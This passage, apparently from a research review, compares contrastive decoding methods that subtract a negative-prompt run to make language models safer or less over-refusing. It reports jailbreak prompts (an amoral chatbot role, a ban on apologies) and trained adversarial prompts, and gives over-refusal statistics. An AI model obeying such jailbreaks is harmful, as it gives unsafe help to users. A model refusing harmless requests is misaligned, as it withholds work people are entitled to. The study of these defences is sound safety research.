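The adversarial prompt is trained with the same losses, but the first two groups are swapped, so harmful answers become more likely and refusals less likely. The third loss is unchanged, so the two prompts should produce similar scores for harmless requests, and subtraction should have little effect there. A handwritten prompt has no such safeguard. If it describes the assistant as unhelpful and dishonest, it may evoke those traits even when the user asks for a recipe.

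During decoding, ACD runs the model once with each soft prompt, computes s − αn with α = 0.5, and picks the highest-scoring token.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on five safety benchmarks, using 100 harmful requests from each, with ChatGPT as the judge. The table gives average harmless rates.

| Model | Safe prompt, no subtraction | Handwritten opposite prompt subtracted | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
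| Llama-2-uncensored-7B | 50.4% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8B | 72.0% | 85.6% | 98.6% |
| Bloom-7B | 41.6% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 72.6% | 83.0% | 92.2% |
| Guanaco-13B | 78.6% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.4% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Average | 71.4% | 84.4% | 92.4% |

On average, ACD cut the share of harmful replies from 15.6% with the handwritten prompt to 7.6%. Subtracting a null prompt gave 14.6%, slightly better than the handwritten opposite. The advantage of trained prompts was largest for models with weak safety training and disappeared for Vicuna-13B. The AAAI version adds two chat models with more extensive safety training, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both already scored between 98% and 100% on its three benchmarks, so their results are almost no evidence of how vivid a negative prompt should be.

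### Which trained prompt made the difference

ACD replaces both the positive and the negative prompt, so these averages support the second view less strongly than they seem to. A better positive prompt would make replies safer even if the negative prompt stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues report that the safeguarding prompt, used alone, produced safer replies than the handwritten safe prompt.

They also swapped the prompts one at a time on the two uncensored Llama models, using three of the benchmarks. The table shows the averages of those results alongside the matching figures from the main test.

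| Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Nothing subtracted | 46.3% | 72.3% |
| Handwritten | Handwritten | 82.3% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten | Trained | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| Trained | Handwritten | 88.0% | 97.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 94.7% | 99.3% |

Training only the negative prompt, with the handwritten positive prompt kept, added 1.3 points on Llama 2 and 4.3 on Llama 3. Training only the positive prompt added 5.7 and 11.7 points. Training the positive prompt therefore accounts for more of ACD's advantage over handwritten prompts on both models.

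The 1.3-point gain on Llama 2 amounts to four requests out of 300, and the results differed between benchmarks. The trained negative prompt raised the harmless rate from 72% to 82% on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, but lowered it from 94% to 87% on HarmfulQA. When used alone, the trained prompt produced more harmful responses than the handwritten one, as it was trained to do. If the gain depended only on how harmful the negative prompt was, the harmless rate should not have fallen on HarmfulQA.

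On Llama 2, training the negative prompt helped more when the positive prompt was also trained, adding 6.7 points. On Llama 3, it added only 1.7 points in that case, but the rate was already 97.7% and had little room to rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute ACD's success to a strong contrast between the two prompts. That explanation fits these results better than the idea that the negative prompt should be as harmful as possible, because a safer positive prompt also widens the contrast.

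The trained negative prompt also failed badly when the positive run had no system prompt, with harmless rates between 10% and 23%. The AAAI version explains that both runs were then unsafe, so there was little difference between them.

Some of the best evidence for a strong negative character comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Zhao and colleagues put two of them in front of AdvBench requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct. One asks the model to play an amoral, Machiavellian chatbot, and the other forbids apologies and the usual phrases of refusal. ACD raised the harmless rate from 21% to 75% against the first and from 44% to 96% against the second. They argue that the adversarial prompt is itself a kind of jailbreak, so subtracting it removes some of the same effect. This is plausible, but they did not report results for a handwritten negative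 prompt, and the trained positive prompt may again have contributed.

### Other trained contrasts and the cost of a stronger one

More recent work on factual accuracy has also moved from writing the negative side to training it. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) trains two control tokens, one that makes the model stick to its source documents and one that makes it stray from them, and contrasts them using the third formula with β = 0.2. *DHI* (2026) induces false statements by changing the training loss, and presents not needing prompt design as an advantage. These methods avoid the problem of wording, but the unwanted character can no longer be changed just by editing a sentence.

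A stronger contrast can also make a model refuse too often. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) points out that ROSE raises the probability of refusal for every request, and argues that no fixed contrast can both prevent needless refusals and keep a model safe. A negative character that complies more eagerly would make refusal even more likely, including on harmless requests, unless something limits its effect on those requests.

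ACD's third loss is meant to do this, and general ability held up fairly well. A judge compared each model's answers to 100 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval with those of an older OpenAI model. The share of comparisons the model won stayed at 83% for Llama-2-uncensored, rose from 88% to 89% for Llama-3-uncensored, and fell from 92% to 85% for Guanaco-7B. But everyday instructions are an easy test of over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and running ACD on them with trained and handwritten negative prompts would show whether the more harmful character causes more needless refusals.

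## The view that much of the gain does not come from the character

Researchers have replaced the description of the unwanted character with random letters, a single space, no prompt at all, and descriptions of polite text or a nonsensical juggler. Each replacement improved scores in at least one test. If subtraction worked by removing the character, these replacements should have brought no gain. On the third view, much of the gain therefore comes from the arithmetic or the positive prompt.

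### Polite, garbled and blank descriptions

Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, tested this on the self-debiasing method of Schick and colleagues. They used GPT-2 Large and 1,200 highly toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from the internet. Perspective API again scored the continuations for six attributes. Their protocol has three pass-or-fail tests:

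- Specification polarity: the researchers replace each description with its opposite, so "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" becomes "polite, respectful, or reasonable language". A method passes if the output becomes worse than with no method at all.
- Specification importance: they replace the descriptions with random characters or blanks. A method fails if either works about as well as the original descriptions.
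- Domain transferability: they repeat both tests on 1,200 randomly chosen prompts, most of them harmless. Only a method that has passed the first two tests can pass this one.

Each blank was a single space, because an empty string would have left the model's output unchanged. The researchers averaged the random-character results over five sets. Without self-debiasing, the average rate of undesired text was 22.2%. The table gives the rate at three penalty strengths. Its last column gives each prompt's reduction as a share of the reduction with the original descriptions.

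| Negative prompts | λ = 10 | λ = 50 | λ = 100 | Share of reduction at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 16.2% | 11.1% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Opposites | 18.7% | 15.0% | 13.0% | 74% |
| Random characters | 20.9% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 51% |
| Blanks | 22.7% | 20.2% | 19.0% | 26% |

Self-debiasing failed the polarity test, since penalising polite language also made the text less toxic. It passed the importance test, but that test is lenient, since random characters achieved half the reduction at λ = 100. The paper lists domain transferability as a pass in its text but as a fail in its summary table. A fail follows from the paper's own rule, because the method had already failed on polarity. The discrepancy matters little, because undesired text was so rare after the randomly chosen prompts (0.25% on average, or about three continuations per attribute) that changes in the rate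 mean almost nothing.

The opposites are not a clean control. Morabito and colleagues also tried instructing the model to be "positive, polite, respectful" and so on, with no subtraction. This raised the rate of undesired text from 22.2% to 27.3% on GPT-2 but lowered it from 11.9% to 7.2% on GPT-3. The instruction apparently steered GPT-2 toward the subject of manners without steering it toward good manners in particular. A description of polite text may therefore have made rude text more likely too, in which case subtracting it would have worked for the intended reason.

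Random characters are a better placebo, because in the same instruction template they raised GPT-2's rate only to 23.3%. Yet using them as negative prompts at λ = 100 lowered the rate by 6.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different templates, but the result fits poorly with the second view, under which a prompt that barely raises the rate should also do little to lower it when used as a negative prompt.

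These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones for GPT2-XL, because Perspective API changes over time. After one update, the average for the same test at λ = 10 fell from 28.6% to 16.2%.

### Null and random-word prompts in ROSE

Zhong and colleagues compared their two descriptions of a bad assistant with a null prompt and with the random-word prompt about a juggler. Scores are percent accuracy for Alpaca-7B.

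| Prompt subtracted | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary decoding) | 68.80 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Null prompt | 71.42 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.72 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Key words reversed | 72.14 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Manual | 72.49 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

The CValues results strongly support the third view. The null prompt produced 71% of the manual prompt's gain, and random words produced 79%. The manual prompt outscored random words by 0.77 points, or 13 questions.

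On SafetyBench, random words brought no gain in Chinese and a small loss in English, while the null prompt lowered scores by 2.8 points in Chinese and 5.1 in English. These results rule out the broad claim that subtracting almost anything helps. The share of the gain that comes from the character also depends on the benchmark, so a figure such as 79% is not a general result.

SafetyBench is not decisive either, because even the manual prompt barely raised scores there. The 0.5-point gain in English is about one standard error of a single score on a test of 11,435 questions. ROSE's largest gains came on harmful requests that the model answered in free text, and Zhong and colleagues did not report results for the null or random-word prompts on those requests.

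Another of their results gives some support to this view. The base version of Llama 2 has no training in following instructions, so it should be worse at acting a part than a chat model. Yet ROSE raised the base model's CValues score from 56.48% to 63.03%, a larger gain than for any of the three tuned versions in the comparison. But the base model also had the most room to improve, and as a share of that room, its gain was about the same as that of Llama 2's chat version.

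### Removing the bad character, then the safe prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested null prompts on harmful requests with free-text replies. Subtracting a null prompt gave a slightly higher average harmless rate (85.4%) than subtracting the handwritten bad character (84.4%).

The difference is 33 replies out of 3,500, so this is best read as a tie. The null prompt did better on four models and worse on three. Its largest lead was on Llama-3-uncensored (91.2% against 85.6%), and its largest deficit was on Guanaco-13B (85.2% against 88.6%). On average, describing a harmful assistant added nothing measurable to the effect of leaving the safe prompt out of the second run.

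The null prompt even did about as well as the trained bad character from ACD, as long as the positive prompt was handwritten. The table gives average harmless rates for the two uncensored Llama models on the three benchmarks where Zhao and colleagues swapped the prompts.

| Prompt subtracted | Llama 2, handwritten safe prompt | Llama 2, trained safe prompt | Llama 3, handwritten safe prompt | Llama 3, trained safe prompt |
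|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 87.7% | 79.3% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten bad character | 82.3% | 88.0% | 86.0% | 97.7% |
| Trained bad character | 83.7% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 99.3% |

With the trained safe prompt, the order reversed. On Llama 2, the trained bad character's rate was 15.4 points higher than the null prompt's, the best evidence in these results that a bad character can matter a great deal. On Llama 3, all three rates were close to the maximum.

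Zhao and colleagues also kept the trained bad character and removed the safe prompt, which produced the harmless rates of 10% to 23% reported earlier. Whether subtraction helped depends on the harmless rate of the bare model, which was the positive run in this test. Zhao and colleagues plot that rate in a separate chart but leave it out of the table containing these results. It was probably low, because both models were tuned on data without safety examples. Subtraction helped a little if the bare model's rate was below 10% to 23%, and did harm if it was above. In either case, at least 77% of replies on every benchmark remained harmful. Even a strongly evoked bad character could not make these models safe without a safe prompt, which worked well without the character.

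Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on ordinary tasks in models that had not been trained on the benchmark's collection of instructions. Alpaca-7B scored 23.61 with ordinary decoding, 31.21 when they subtracted a run with no instruction, and 31.38 when they subtracted a run with the "opposite" instruction. Subtracting the run with no instruction therefore gave 98% of the gain from the opposite instruction. For T0-3B, another instruction-tuned model, a random word scored slightly higher than the opposite instruction (29.49 against 29.46).

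### Amplifying the positive prompt

A null prompt can help because subtracting it strengthens the positive prompt. If n now stands for the logits of the model with no system prompt, the third formula can be rearranged:

s + β(s − n) = n + (1 + β)(s − n).

The right-hand side starts from the unprompted model and adds the effect of the positive prompt, s − n, multiplied by 1 + β. At α = 0.5, β is 1, so the effect is doubled. At α = 0.7, the setting ROSE uses for multiple-choice questions, the effect is multiplied by about 3.3.

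Suppose "Sure" scores 2.0 higher than "Sorry" in the unprompted model, and a safe prompt reduces the lead to 0.4. The safe prompt has shifted the scores by 1.6 toward "Sorry", but greedy decoding still picks "Sure". Doubling the shift to 3.2 puts "Sorry" ahead by 1.2, so strengthening the effect of a weak safe prompt can change the output without involving a bad character.

If this is the mechanism, subtracting a null prompt should help where the positive prompt already helps by itself. ROSE's results are consistent with this. For Alpaca-7B, adding the positive prompt under ordinary decoding raised the CValues score from 65.77% to 68.80%, and subtracting the null prompt added another 2.6 points. On SafetyBench in English, the positive prompt raised the score only from 59.90% to 60.20%, and subtracting the null prompt lowered it by 5.1 points. Multiplying an effect by 3.3 is harmful if little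 of it is useful. This would explain why the two benchmarks disagree, though two benchmarks are weak evidence.

Random words can work in the same way. The juggler prompt doesn't ask for safe answers, so the contrast strengthens that request. A prompt describing a bad assistant also leaves the request out, so some of the gain credited to the assistant's faults may come from this omission instead.

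Two other tests by Kim and colleagues support this view. Both put more of the positive run's content into the negative run, and material in both runs tends to cancel, so it gets no boost. When they subtracted a prompt containing both the original instruction and the opposite one, performance did not improve, even though the contrary character was still there. They also tried including two worked examples in both runs instead of only in the positive one. With no instruction in the negative run, this lowered Tk-Large's score from 47.94 to 46.95, below the 47.63 it scored under ordinary decoding.

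Amplification cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues' trained safe prompt was safer than the handwritten one when used alone, so amplifying it should have worked at least as well. But on Llama 2, subtracting the null prompt instead gave 79.3% with the trained prompt and 87.7% with the handwritten one. Amplification also cannot explain the results of Morabito and colleagues, because self-debiasing has no positive prompt to amplify.

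### Flattening the probabilities

If a negative prompt raises a token's probability by one percentage point, self-debiasing cuts the token's weight by 63% at λ = 100 but by only 10% at λ = 10.

Any prefix, even a meaningless one, will slightly raise or lower the probabilities of likely tokens. The method penalises rises without rewarding falls, and with six prompts it uses the largest rise. Rare tokens mostly receive little penalty, because the penalty depends on the absolute rise. This flattens the distribution, shifting probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. After a highly toxic prompt, many of the likely tokens will be toxic, so flattening alone could make the text less toxic.

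This explanation is an inference from the formula, but it fits what Morabito and colleagues found. Blanks brought no benefit at λ = 10 and a 3.2-point reduction at λ = 100. They also did less than random characters, which is expected if six identical blanks produce one set of accidental shifts while six different strings produce six sets.

Subtracting logits also flattens probabilities, through the leftover temperature described earlier. Kim and colleagues observed that when a model leaned heavily towards "True" on a task, subtraction made its answers more balanced and raised the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens. Some of that is automatic, since at their usual α of 0.3, even subtracting the logits of an identical run would turn a 90–10 split into 82–18.

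However, temperature does not change which token is most likely, so it does not affect greedy decoding. Zhong and colleagues used greedy decoding as their baseline, Zhao and colleagues used it for all their replies, and Kim and colleagues mainly used it too. Flattening of this kind might explain gains in sampled text, but not the gains in those tests.

### A constant push towards one answer

A negative run can favour the same answer on nearly every question. Subtracting it then pushes the model towards the other answer, whatever the question. This raises accuracy if the model was giving that answer too rarely.

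Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found this in models that answer questions about images. They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as whether a picture contains a chair, where the correct answer is "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the scores the model produces for a blurred or noisy version of the picture. These degraded pictures mostly made the model answer "No" rather than imagine objects as intended, so subtracting their scores pushed it towards "Yes".

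The effect on accuracy depended on how often the model already said "Yes". On one set of pictures, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time. VCD raised that to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, the model already said "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues then tried changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close, without a second run. This crude rule reached 89.6% accuracy on the first set, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

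*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) replaced the contrast with a constant, added to LLaVA-v1.5-7B's preference for "Yes" over "No" on each of 9,000 POPE questions. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for the best of three contrastive methods. The researchers chose the constant on the same questions, which favours it slightly, but tuning one number leaves little scope for overfitting.

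They also replaced each method's question-by-question adjustments with their average. VCD improved from 85.04% to 86.48%, and a method that hides the most informative parts of the picture improved from 85.89% to 86.43%. The variation between questions had therefore been making the answers worse, even though any information about the picture would have to be in that variation.

The third method is the closest to persona contrast because it subtracts the scores the model produces under a misleading role instruction. It did not improve accuracy, scoring 85.04%, which is below greedy decoding. Replacing its effect with a constant equal to the average effect gave 84.93%. The method lowered wrong "Yes" answers by only 0.11 more than right ones, while "Yes" typically led by 3.16.

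Some gains in sampled text come from the plausibility cut-off rather than the character. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. A cut-off at a tenth of the top probability removes "Yes", so sampling always produces the right answer. In the 2026 study, the cut-off alone reduced the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B image descriptions containing invented objects from 57.4% to 53.4%, while VCD with the same cut-off reduced it only to 57.2%. Greedy decoding had the lowest share, 50.0%. The cut-off cannot explain ROSE's gains, because ROSE's pseudo-code does not include one, but it could affect methods such as PromptCD when they sample.

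A constant push could raise scores on safety benchmarks in a similar way. DangerousQA and the five benchmarks in Zhao and colleagues' main test consist of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score close to 100%. In the invented example with "Sure" ahead by 0.4, adding 0.5 to "Sorry" on every request would produce a refusal as reliably as wording A did, but the model would also refuse more harmless requests. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report a comparison with such a constant. This control would be easy to add, provided the test included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

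The evidence from images is not conclusive for text. Answering a yes-or-no question depends on a single margin, the one between "yes" and "no", whereas a safe free-text reply involves many choices, and a bad character's preferences may vary between requests.

### What the real descriptions still add

The main reply to the third view is that real descriptions still did best in the tests by Morabito and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues. In Morabito's test, the original descriptions reduced undesired text to 16.2% at λ = 10, while random characters reduced it to 15.8% at λ = 100, ten times the strength. The earlier perplexity scores showed that the lower setting also disturbs ordinary text much less.

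The placebo effect was also smaller at low strength. At λ = 10, random characters produced 22% of the original descriptions' reduction, compared with 51% at λ = 100. The third view is therefore most persuasive at high strength. Part of the descriptions' advantage may still come from how closely they match Perspective API's definitions.

In ROSE, the manual negative prompt scored highest on CValues and on both versions of SafetyBench, followed each time by reversed key words, random words and the null prompt. The manual prompt led random words by 0.8 to 1.2 points. These margins are small and come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, but the same ranking on three tests is less likely to be due to chance than a ranking on one.

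The null prompt is also a problematic control, because a model without a system prompt is not necessarily neutral. Alpaca-7B gave harmless answers to 25% of DangerousQA questions with no system prompt and to 24% under the manual reverse prompt, so its null run was already about as unsafe as the run with the bad character. A good result from subtracting the null run is evidence that a written description of the character is unnecessary, but not that bad behaviour in the subtracted run is irrelevant.

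This limits how far the results extend to newer chat models, many of which refuse harmful requests without being told to. Such a model would also refuse in the null run, so subtracting that run would amplify only what the system prompt adds. Random words avoid the problem only if the model is no more reckless with them than with its usual prompt. Zhong and colleagues did not report whether this was true for the juggler.

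## Whether the model will play the unwanted part

Decoding against a character depends on the negative prompt moving the model towards that character. Alpaca-7B readily imitated the unwanted character, but a chat model with more safety training may refuse. Subtracting its predictions under the negative prompt then makes refusals less likely, as with wording C in the earlier invented example.

### When a refusal in the second run does harm

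A refusal in the second run does not always cause this failure, because the result depends on how strongly each run favours refusing. Let R(s) be the lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" under the positive prompt, and R(n) the same lead under the negative prompt. With the third formula, the final lead is

R(s) + β(R(s) − R(n)).

Suppose R(s) is 5, R(n) is 3 and β is 1. The model refuses under both prompts, but less firmly under the negative one, so the contrast raises the lead from 5 to 7. If R(n) is 8 instead, the lead falls to 2 and the model still refuses. It complies only once R(n) exceeds 10, which is twice R(s).

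The risk is greater when the positive run favors refusal only slightly. If R(s) is 0.5, for example, any R(n) above 1 turns the refusal into compliance. Developers also need the method most for these borderline requests, because it is unnecessary when the model already refuses firmly.

The replies a model gives under a negative prompt are therefore a poor test of the prompt. Two wordings can both produce refusals even though one weakens the lead of "Sorry" and the other strengthens it. Bi and colleagues found similar hidden shifts in factual answers. They also found that a negative prompt can have very little effect. Their prompt to answer from memory tended to raise the score of the remembered answer, but barely changed the score of the answer in the supplied text.

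The large safety gains reported for chat models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct show that safety training does not always stop the method from working. However, the adversarial text around the requests in that test may also have made the model more likely to play the bad character in the second run. Plain harmful requests would be a harder test of whether it plays that character.

### Subtracting a safety prompt

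Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, used the reversed effect on purpose. They wanted to stop models from refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Their method, Self-CD, runs the model once with a safety prompt, giving logits s, and once with no system prompt, giving logits n. It then removes the effect of the safety prompt, multiplied by a ratio r:

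s − r(s − n) = n + (r − 1)(n − s).

At r = 1, this is the model with no system prompt. Above 1, it is the third formula with β = r − 1 and the safety prompt as the negative prompt, which reverses the usual roles. Shi and colleagues recommend r = 2.5, or β = 1.5.

With the safety prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 54.4% of XSTest's safe questions. Removing the prompt lowered this to 38.0%, and Self-CD's subtraction lowered it to 10.0%, a further 28 points. Across eight models of that period, the refusal rate averaged 37% with the prompt, 21% without it and 5% with Self-CD.

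A negative prompt describing a villain would have the same effect if it made the model more likely to refuse. The arithmetic affects needless and necessary refusals alike. Shi and colleagues reported almost no loss of safety, but a retest in *Please refuse to answer me!* found a clear loss on newer models. The table gives refusal rates for harmless requests from three benchmarks and malicious requests from JailBench.

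| Model | Harmless requests, ordinary | Harmless requests, Self-CD | JailBench, ordinary | JailBench, Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 19.9% | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 41.2% | 36.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 8.7% | 99% | 88% |

In the retest, refusals on XSTest's unsafe questions fell by no more than two points. Shi and colleagues had used the same questions to check safety, which may explain why they saw so little harm.

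*Please refuse to answer me!* also compared each model's scores under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" with its scores under no system prompt, and tested both adding and subtracting the difference. Always adding it raised needless refusals from an average of 29.5% to 48.0%, but raised refusals of malicious requests only from 99.5% to 99.8%. Always subtracting it lowered needless refusals to 14.8% and refusals of malicious requests to 97.5%. On models like these, a push towards refusal can barely increase refusals of plain harmful requests, but it causes many more refusals of harmless ones.

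### How well models play immoral characters

A model may also accept the role and play it badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of late 2025 to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt cast the model as an expert actor and supplied a character profile and a scene. Another language model deducted points for behaviour that did not fit the character. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, with only a small further drop for villains.

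Scores for villains ranged from 2.33 for Qwen3-Max to 2.96 for GLM-4.6. Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked near the top for general chat, scored 2.48. The same negative prompt may therefore produce a convincing character in one model and a weak one in another.

Portrayals of hypocritical, deceitful and selfish villains lost some of the most points. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. If a negative prompt describes a dishonest assistant and the model portrays it as openly hostile, subtraction will mainly remove hostility and may leave quiet deception in place. The deductions don't cleanly measure conflict with safety training, though, since villains described as loyal lost even more points than deceitful ones.

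*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, first released in January 2026, examined which parts of a character profile make the character hard to play, and found that the profile's content mattered much more than its format. It tested five open models on 211 characters, about half of them immoral. In single-question interviews, scored from 1 to 5, immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 lower than moral ones. In longer scenes with three characters, where average scores ran from about 19 to 45, the gap was 5.9 to 9.2 points. Rewriting the structured profiles as continuous prose changed scores by at most 0.07 points in the interviews and 2.5 in the scenes, in no consistent direction.

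The fall was steepest for motivations, especially a character's goals and morality. Personality traits such as extraversion stayed fairly stable, and abilities and relationships were in between. To measure the effect of motivations, the study rewrote parts of moral characters' profiles to be immoral. The table shows the change in points on the longer scenes.

| Part rewritten | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
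|---|---|---|
| Goal | −12.1 | −14.7 |
| Morality | −11.6 | −12.8 |
| All motivations | −12.2 | −15.5 |
| Everything except personal attributes | −22.2 | −19.9 |

An immoral goal alone produced 55% of the score drop from a full rewrite on Qwen3-235B and 74% on DeepSeek-v3.2. These figures probably overstate the effect of immorality, because characters who were immoral from the start scored only 8.4 and 9.2 points below moral ones on the same two models, less than half the drop from a full rewrite. A familiar hero with a villain's aims may also be hard to play because the aims contradict the character.

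Comparing training stages gives better evidence that safety training is partly responsible. After basic instruction training, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 15.9 for fidelity to moral characters and 13.4 for immoral ones. After further training on human preferences, the scores were 16.7 and 7.0. After a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers, they were 15.2 and 7.6.

This suggests that "you want to mislead the user" may have less influence in a negative prompt than "you are blunt and talkative". The second run could then reproduce the character's manner better than its aims. However, these scores are for finished scenes, and a model's logits can still shift in a useful direction when it plays a character poorly.

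In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models given a persona at first followed more harmful requests than the same models without one, but also refused more harmless requests. Subtracting a run with such a persona would therefore encourage refusal of harmful requests and discourage refusal of harmless ones. As the conversations continued, the refusal rate for harmful requests moved back towards that of the models without personas. If an unwanted character fades in the same way, a negative prompt that works on the first reply may have less effect later in a long conversation.

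### The default assistant as the unwanted character

In most of their tests, Dong and colleagues used a default prompt as the negative prompt, so decoding contrasted against the model's usual manner. This avoided the problem of the model refusing the unwanted role, because a chat model follows a default prompt without difficulty. The positive prompt described the harder role.

In one test, models were told to act as a student who is weak at maths and then given school-level word problems. Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91.0% correctly, compared with 92.5% when told to act as a strong student. Contrast at β = 1 cut the weak student's accuracy to 31.5%, and β = 2 cut it to 11.0%. The instruction alone had hardly changed the answers, but it had shifted the model's token scores enough for contrast to have a large effect.

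Likewise, a negative prompt that describes a villain may have little visible effect but still produce scores that differ usefully from the positive run's, provided they differ in the right direction. The weak-student prompt moved the scores towards wrong answers, as intended, but a villain prompt that the model rejects may move them towards refusal.

Stronger contrast also damaged behaviour that Dong and colleagues wanted to keep. The strong student's accuracy fell only to 90.0% at β = 1, but to 75.5% at β = 2. The weak student lost 20.5 points between those settings and the strong student lost 14.5, so much of the weak student's loss may be general damage to the model's maths rather than better imitation of a weak student.

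Another test restricted chatbots to one subject, such as medicine, and checked whether they refused other questions. As β rose from 0 to 2, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of plain off-topic questions rose from 17.9% to 80.7%, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 98.9% to 43.9%. In the paper's results, acceptance fell on all five models, although its text says that acceptance stayed stable or even increased.

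In the same test, Dong and colleagues compared the default negative prompt with their handwritten "overly helpful assistant" prompt, which tells the model to answer regardless of its role. The table gives their results at β = 2. Disguised questions are off-topic questions reworded to trick the chatbot into answering.

| Model | Legitimate accepted: no contrast | Default prompt | Handwritten prompt | Disguised refused: no contrast | Default prompt | Handwritten prompt |
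|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 43.9% | 97.1% | 1.4% | 30.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3% | 25.1% | 76.1% | 35.1% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8% | 75.0% | 92.9% | 44.7% | 67.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4% | 73.1% | 93.6% | 17.7% | 43.2% | 15.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3% | 61.0% | 93.8% | 13.5% | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The choice of negative prompt made a large difference. The handwritten prompt kept the chatbots useful for legitimate questions, while the default prompt made them refuse more questions of every kind. On a score that combines acceptance and refusal, the default prompt did better on four of the five models.

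The default prompt led to more refusals of disguised questions than the handwritten prompt on every model in the table. On four of them, the handwritten prompt produced fewer refusals than no contrast at all. These results contradict Dong and colleagues' claim that the handwritten prompt is particularly effective against disguised questions.

This looks like the reversed effect described above. If telling a model to ignore its role made it more likely to refuse, refusal would score higher in the second run than in the first, and subtraction would make the model answer more questions. Qwen-2.5-7B fits this explanation best, since its refusals of plain off-topic questions also fell, from 65.5% to 54.2%. Checking the explanation would require the second run's scores, which the paper does not report.

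### Descriptions, roles and system prompts

No published study appears to compare an attribute description, a role-play framing and a system prompt as negative prompts on one recent model. These three options overlap, because a system prompt is a position in the input and can contain either a description or a role. A fair comparison would need to vary the form of the text and its position separately.

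A safety-trained model is probably less likely to refuse "The following text contains a threat" than "You are a dishonest assistant", because the first sentence only describes a text. But the early tests of descriptions and keywords used GPT-2, which continues whatever text it is given. A chat model may treat such a description as a message to answer or as a warning to be careful.

Yi and colleagues made the nearest comparison of role-play wordings, testing both "You are the character of" and "You are playing the role of". Villains scored 2.61 with the first wording and 2.60 with the second, and the scores differed by at most 0.06 at any moral level. This suggests that telling a model it is only acting does little to counteract its training. The study did not subtract either prompt during decoding.

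*Please refuse to answer me!* tested four system prompts for contrast on Qwen3-8B. Three described an assistant that puts helpfulness first, balances helpfulness with safety, or puts safety first, and the fourth was the direct command to refuse. With a method that chooses at each token whether to add or subtract the contrast, needless refusals were 13.2%, 11.8%, 9.6% and 7.9%, in that order, against 14.8% under ordinary decoding. The command led to the fewest needless refusals, but it also called for much more refusal than the other prompts, so the test does not separate the effect of a prompt's form from that of its content.

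Dong and colleagues varied the wording of the positive prompt and kept the negative prompt the same. They wrote five versions of a set of formatting rules and measured how often a model followed them. Accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without contrast and from 65.0% to 68.6% with contrast at β = 1, so contrast roughly halved the spread between wordings.

*STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis by Trache (2026), used role-play negative prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, with one fixed wording for each type of toxic language. It measured how closely the toxicity scores of replies matched those of answers that users had accepted. Subtraction at β = 0.25 made the match 15% worse, while β = 2.2 made it 10% better. The model refusing the role is unlikely to explain the worse match at β = 0.25, because stronger subtraction should then have made the match even worse. Results also varied widely between samples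 of questions.

A direct test could list the same faults in each framing, place each version in the system prompt and then in the user's message, and measure R(n) on harmful and harmless requests. A refusal usually shows in the first few tokens, so the test would not need full replies.

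## Whether searching for the best prompt overfits the benchmark

A developer can search for the best negative prompt by testing several on a benchmark and keeping the top scorer. The search overfits if the winner's benchmark score overstates how well it works elsewhere. The winner may have scored well by chance on the questions used, it may suit only that kind of question, or it may suit the judge that marked the replies. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the effect of chance but doesn't help with the other two problems.

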